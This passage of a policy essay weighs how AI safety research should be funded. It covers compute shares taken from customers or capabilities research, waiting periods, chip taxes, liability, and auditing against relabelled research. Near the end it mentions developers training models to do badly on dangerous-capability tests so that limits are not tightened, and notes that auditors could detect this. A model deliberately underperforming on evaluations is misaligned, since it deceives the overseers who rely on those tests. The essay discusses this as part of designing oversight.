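If the one-third for safety research came from customers' compute, they would lose 44 percent of it. If it came from capabilities research instead, that research would lose 27 percent of its compute. The AI Futures Project's minimums would cut capabilities research by 90 percent, so they are as much a way to slow AI down as to support safety research. They would also give customers more compute than they have now, so developers would still have plenty to sell.

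The usual objection is that China would overtake a country that held its own companies back. The AI Futures Project replies that American developers are only about four to eight months ahead, but that Chinese developers depend so much on American models and discoveries that they would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. The United States could slow down for part of that year, use the time to protect model weights from theft, and speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. This is plausible, but the year is the group's own estimate, and if it is wrong, a government that relied on it might find out too late.

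The group admits that a fixed share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. Time would be more valuable later, when progress is more dangerous and better models can help with safety research. The group would therefore prefer to eventually limit the risk itself, for instance to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per developer per month, as estimated by outside assessors. Three developers that each ran that risk for 18 months would have a 42 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between them (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). Even this very loose limit might be hard to meet. Shares of compute are also easier to check than estimates of risk, and harder for a hostile government to use against one company.

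### Customers or capabilities research

The 50, 5 and 45 percent in the example come from Gan, who uses a model of a single developer to work out whether extra compute for safety should be taken from customers or from capabilities research. This model is separate from his model of a race.

The model covers a period of very rapid progress. It begins when AI can do all of the developer's programming and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer's compute doubles every six months. At any time, the monthly danger of losing control of AI is

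(h + k·v) · exp(−S)

Here h is the danger from having models as capable as the current ones, v is the speed of progress, and k is the danger that each step forward adds. S is the safety knowledge researchers have built up, and every increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger from then on. Half of the normal learning needs no dedicated compute, because the developer learns from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up total learning by only about a fifth.

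If the extra compute for safety comes from customers' share, capabilities research is not delayed. Gan assumes that the value of the service also grows with the square root of compute, so each further cut hurts customers more than the last. Raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent leaves customers with 35.2 percent of compute instead of 45, and lowers the value of their service by 11.5 percent (1 − √(35.2/45) ≈ 0.115). In most of his results, Gan allows customers to lose this much over the period.

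If the compute comes from capabilities research, every later advance is delayed. Halving that research's share to 25 percent slows it to 71 percent of its former speed and stretches the 18 months to about 22. (The delay would be longer if the developer weren't constantly adding chips.) Researchers then have more time to prepare for each dangerous capability, but the developer also spends longer exposed to the risks at each level of capability. In Gan's main case the extra preparation matters more, and taking a percentage point of compute from capabilities research reduces the danger 25 percent more than taking one from customers.

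But delay costs customers in two ways. They wait longer for better models, and they wait longer for the chips that capabilities research will no longer need when the period ends. The cost of waiting for the chips depends on how many of them customers can use. They might want them all, since Anthropic's prospectus says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. But the company also warns investors that it may end up holding equipment that doesn't suit its needs, which could include chips it had set up for training. Gan compares the two extremes, starting from the split in which customers have 35.2 percent:

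| | Customers can use all the freed compute | Customers can use none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' share of compute after the period | 95% | 45% |
| Rise in the value of their service at the end | 64% | 13% |
| Danger removed per unit of lost service, if customers pay | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Danger removed per unit of lost service, if capabilities research pays | 0.062 | 0.111 |

(The 13 percent rise comes from customers getting back the compute they had given up for safety.)

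Customers can either give up some service now or accept slower capabilities research. For the same reduction in danger, they lose equally either way if they can use 63.5 percent of all compute after the period. If they can use more, finishing on time is worth enough to them that they do better to give up some service now. If they can use less, they do better to accept slower capabilities research. The 63.5 percent threshold is therefore the share of compute customers could use in future and isn't a target for safety spending.

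### From 75 to 51 percent

In Gan's main case, the timing of safety research matters more than where its compute comes from. He starts with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent, taken from the compute that serves customers, lowers this to 58 percent. Suppose the developer instead puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start, then reduces the share to 5 percent by the time models are halfway to their final level. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 51 percent, with the same loss to customers. Early knowledge reduces all the later danger, and customers lose less from early cuts because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. Cutting capabilities research as well would lower the figure by less than one more percentage point. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the same approach reduces it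 to 14 percent.

None of these percentages estimates the real danger. As in his model of a race, Gan borrowed the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, along with the judgement that a stricter safety regime could cut the risk to 40 percent. He treated that reduction as the effect of a year's pause and set the productivity of safety research to match. The fall from 75 to 51 percent is therefore not evidence that safety research works, because Gan built that assumption into the model. If safety research were only a quarter as productive, the model would give a 98 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and 97 percent if safety received a constant 14.5 percent of compute.

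Gan's preference for early safety work is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's wish for more time late in the period. When he allows cuts in capabilities research, those also come mostly early. The difference may come from assumptions about how useful later models will be. Gan's main case assumes that a month of safety research yields as much at the beginning as at the end, whereas the AI Futures Project expects more capable AI to help with alignment. Gan finds that the argument for putting safety ahead of customers early on can reverse only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the period.

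### What Anthropic's accounts imply

Real developers may divide their compute quite differently. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that serving paying customers accounted for no more than 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025, and no more than 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, covers capabilities research, but also safety research, free users and the company's own use of its models.

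A developer that already uses most of its compute for capabilities research loses less time when it gives up a percentage point. In Gan's model, once that research takes more than 64 percent of compute, it is better to take extra safety compute from research than from customers, however many chips customers could use later. He concludes that, on these accounts, Anthropic should slow capabilities research instead of rationing its customers further. But he concedes that the 73 percent includes so many other uses that the share for capabilities research could be below 64 percent. The 2025 figure, at least 62 percent, was just short of that threshold. Estimates for OpenAI fall on both sides of it, at about three-quarters of compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025.

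As the safety budget grows, the case for taking compute from capabilities research instead of customers also gets stronger. If capabilities research keeps 50 percent of compute, it is better to take from customers only until safety has about 28 percent and customers have 22. After that, each cut hurts customers so much that slowing the research is better, even if customers could use every chip the research would later free.

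The answer also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. If the value falls faster than Gan's square root implies, even a small safety budget should come out of capabilities research. If it falls more slowly, the budget should come out of customer service even when customers can't use the freed chips. Short-run studies of how customers respond to prices suggest that the value falls quickly, but customers may respond more in the long run.

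The model also represents competition only as a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late, so Gan can't show what would happen if one developer slowed down and its rivals changed their plans in response.

### Public money and a tax on chips

Taxpayers could fund more safety research, and the one-third demand applies to public funders too. Publicly funded researchers don't have to compete with a product launch for chips, and they can publish results that would embarrass a developer. The main objection is that public budgets are small compared with what developers spend. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures in Gan. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about $86 million a year, which would cover less than a day and a half of that spending.

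Defenders of public funding can reply that plenty of useful research needs only small models and a few chips. For research that needs more, a government could require developers to provide compute and access to unreleased models. The AI Futures Project's option of donating safety compute to nonprofits would supply some of the compute.

A tax on AI chips would raise the money from the industry, but the idea is still undeveloped. Gan notes that Charles Jones, on the last page of his 2025 paper about how much to spend, asks whether safety research should be funded by a tax on GPUs, the chips most developers use to train and run AI models. If the tax added 1 percent to the cost of compute, Anthropic would pay about $220 million a year at its rate of spending in the second quarter of 2026, more than two and a half times the British institute's budget. Developers would try to pass the cost on to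 customers through higher prices, and shareholders would bear the rest.

Safety research uses the same chips, so the tax would make it more expensive too. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model, more expensive compute makes AI safer only if performance scales faster than safety does. A government could refund the tax on compute for safety research, but it would then have to decide which research qualifies. The revenue might also go to something other than safety research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that taxes on relevant companies could help support people's incomes if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, but he doesn't propose a tax to fund safety research.

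### Liability, and the power to stop training

Liability lets developers set their own safety budgets but makes them pay for more of the harm they cause. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that regulation should add to existing liability, not replace it, so that a developer that obeyed every safety law would still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees with him that liability isn't enough on its own. This seems right for disasters that would cost more than a company owns, though compulsory insurance could cover some of them if insurers can judge the risk. For smaller harms, liability has the advantage that no official has to define safety research.

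In June 2026, Amodei asked for a government power to block the release of a dangerous model. His November proposals would also let regulators block training and internal use, according to Mathur. Developers would have to assess the risks before training or using a new frontier model, and outside evaluators would work inside each company. The law would apply only to frontier developers, and individual states could impose stricter rules, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

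He also proposes that regulators stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until safety and security have improved to match. Diario TI reports that he prefers this to limits on compute, and that a qualified agency would set the levels. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed capability thresholds that developers would share.

Under such a rule, the developer pays for the safety research, since it can't train or sell the next model until the work is done. The rule also rewards a developer for finding a cheaper way to make a model safe, whereas a minimum share rewards it only for using compute. The main objection is that there is no agreed test of whether safety has caught up, and Amodei doesn't suggest values for the thresholds. Supporters can reply that developers already decide when their own models are safe enough to release, so an agency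 would make the same judgement with less to gain from approving a release.

Developers might find it hard to set a common pace without a law. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* states that no single company should decide how fast AI advances. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September covers internal controls and outside auditors but, as Gan points out, doesn't set aside any compute for safety research.

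### Sixty days or nine months

Amodei also proposes limiting speed with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors, but could use it for safety research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The wait gives researchers a chance to study a new model before it affects the next one, though it doesn't require anyone to do more safety research.

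Critics think the wait is far too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by only 37 days, because developers could carry on with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that self-improving AI might need only six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

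Amodei replies that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait, and under the proposed law a qualified agency could extend the period for everyone.

The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait, in which developers could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would cause the most delay if AI were improving itself very fast, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to object. Developers would also tend to release a model to the public before using it in their own research, so outsiders could find its faults first.

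Other critics want to forbid the most dangerous systems. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would end the argument over who pays for safety research on those systems, but everyone would give up the benefits they might have brought.

Some people in the industry have the opposite worry. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the regulator. He also expects the large companies to write the rules and keep others out. Le Pogam overlooks Amodei's June proposal, which limited the power to block a model to four kinds of risk and called for protection against political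 favouritism. The danger that large companies will shape the rules is harder to rule out, because smaller companies would be exempt at first but would face the full cost of the rules just as they caught up.

A regulator could also be too weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal framework under which CAISI, the American agency that tests frontier models, must evaluate each one before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. If developers released ten models and CAISI could finish only four evaluations in time, six models would reach the public without a finished evaluation. If developers had to wait for the result, they would have a strong reason to lobby for a better-funded agency, but also for easier tests.

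### How a developer could relabel its research

Any rule about compute requires someone to check how developers use their compute. Inspectors can count chips, recognise very large training runs, and tell whether a job is training a model or serving customers. They may not learn much more about the purpose of the research from the developer's own records. Gan notes that Anthropic plans its compute as a whole, not job by job, and that the company's estimate of about 6 percent for safety relied on best-effort labels for one week.

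Suppose a law requires 25 percent of compute to go to safety, and a developer spends 5 percent on safety and 20 percent on teaching models to follow complicated instructions. If it calls the instruction work alignment, it complies without changing any experiments. It needn't be lying, because a model that follows instructions is in one sense better aligned.

The AI Futures Project proposes making developers publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety compute, which would avoid most arguments over what counts as safety research. A developer that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. But developers might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to frontier models. Publishing research on defeating safeguards could also help attackers.

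The group would therefore begin with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if developers spent it all on capabilities. The minimum would rise towards 25 percent only if the published work mostly improved safety. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold details. Alternatively, auditors inside the company could check the safety projects in private and estimate how much they would improve the developer's own models.

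Even genuine safety research can speed up capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that 25 points of safety compute would advance capabilities as much as another 5 points of capabilities research, and Gan tests the same ratio. In one of his exercises, a regulator gains more from knowing whether this spillover exists than from knowing whether safety research is unusually weak. Auditors should therefore check what a safety project contributes to the next model, as well as whether the project is accurately labeled.

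A minimum share for customers has loopholes too. A developer could sell computing time to a friendly company that uses it to produce training data and sends the data back, or it could train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. Developers might also train their models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities so that the government doesn't tighten the limits. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and by reviewing the developer's research.

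Amodei's waiting period exempts safety research, which brings back the problem of labels. During the 60 days, a developer could ask its new model to find better ways of training an honest assistant, then use the findings to train a more capable one. The AI Futures Project would also like an exemption for safety work, but would drop it if developers abused it. Without it, developers could use the new model for safety research only on the compute whose results they have to publish. The group thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify some compute rules if the penalties were harsh, but it would still prefer auditors working inside the companies.
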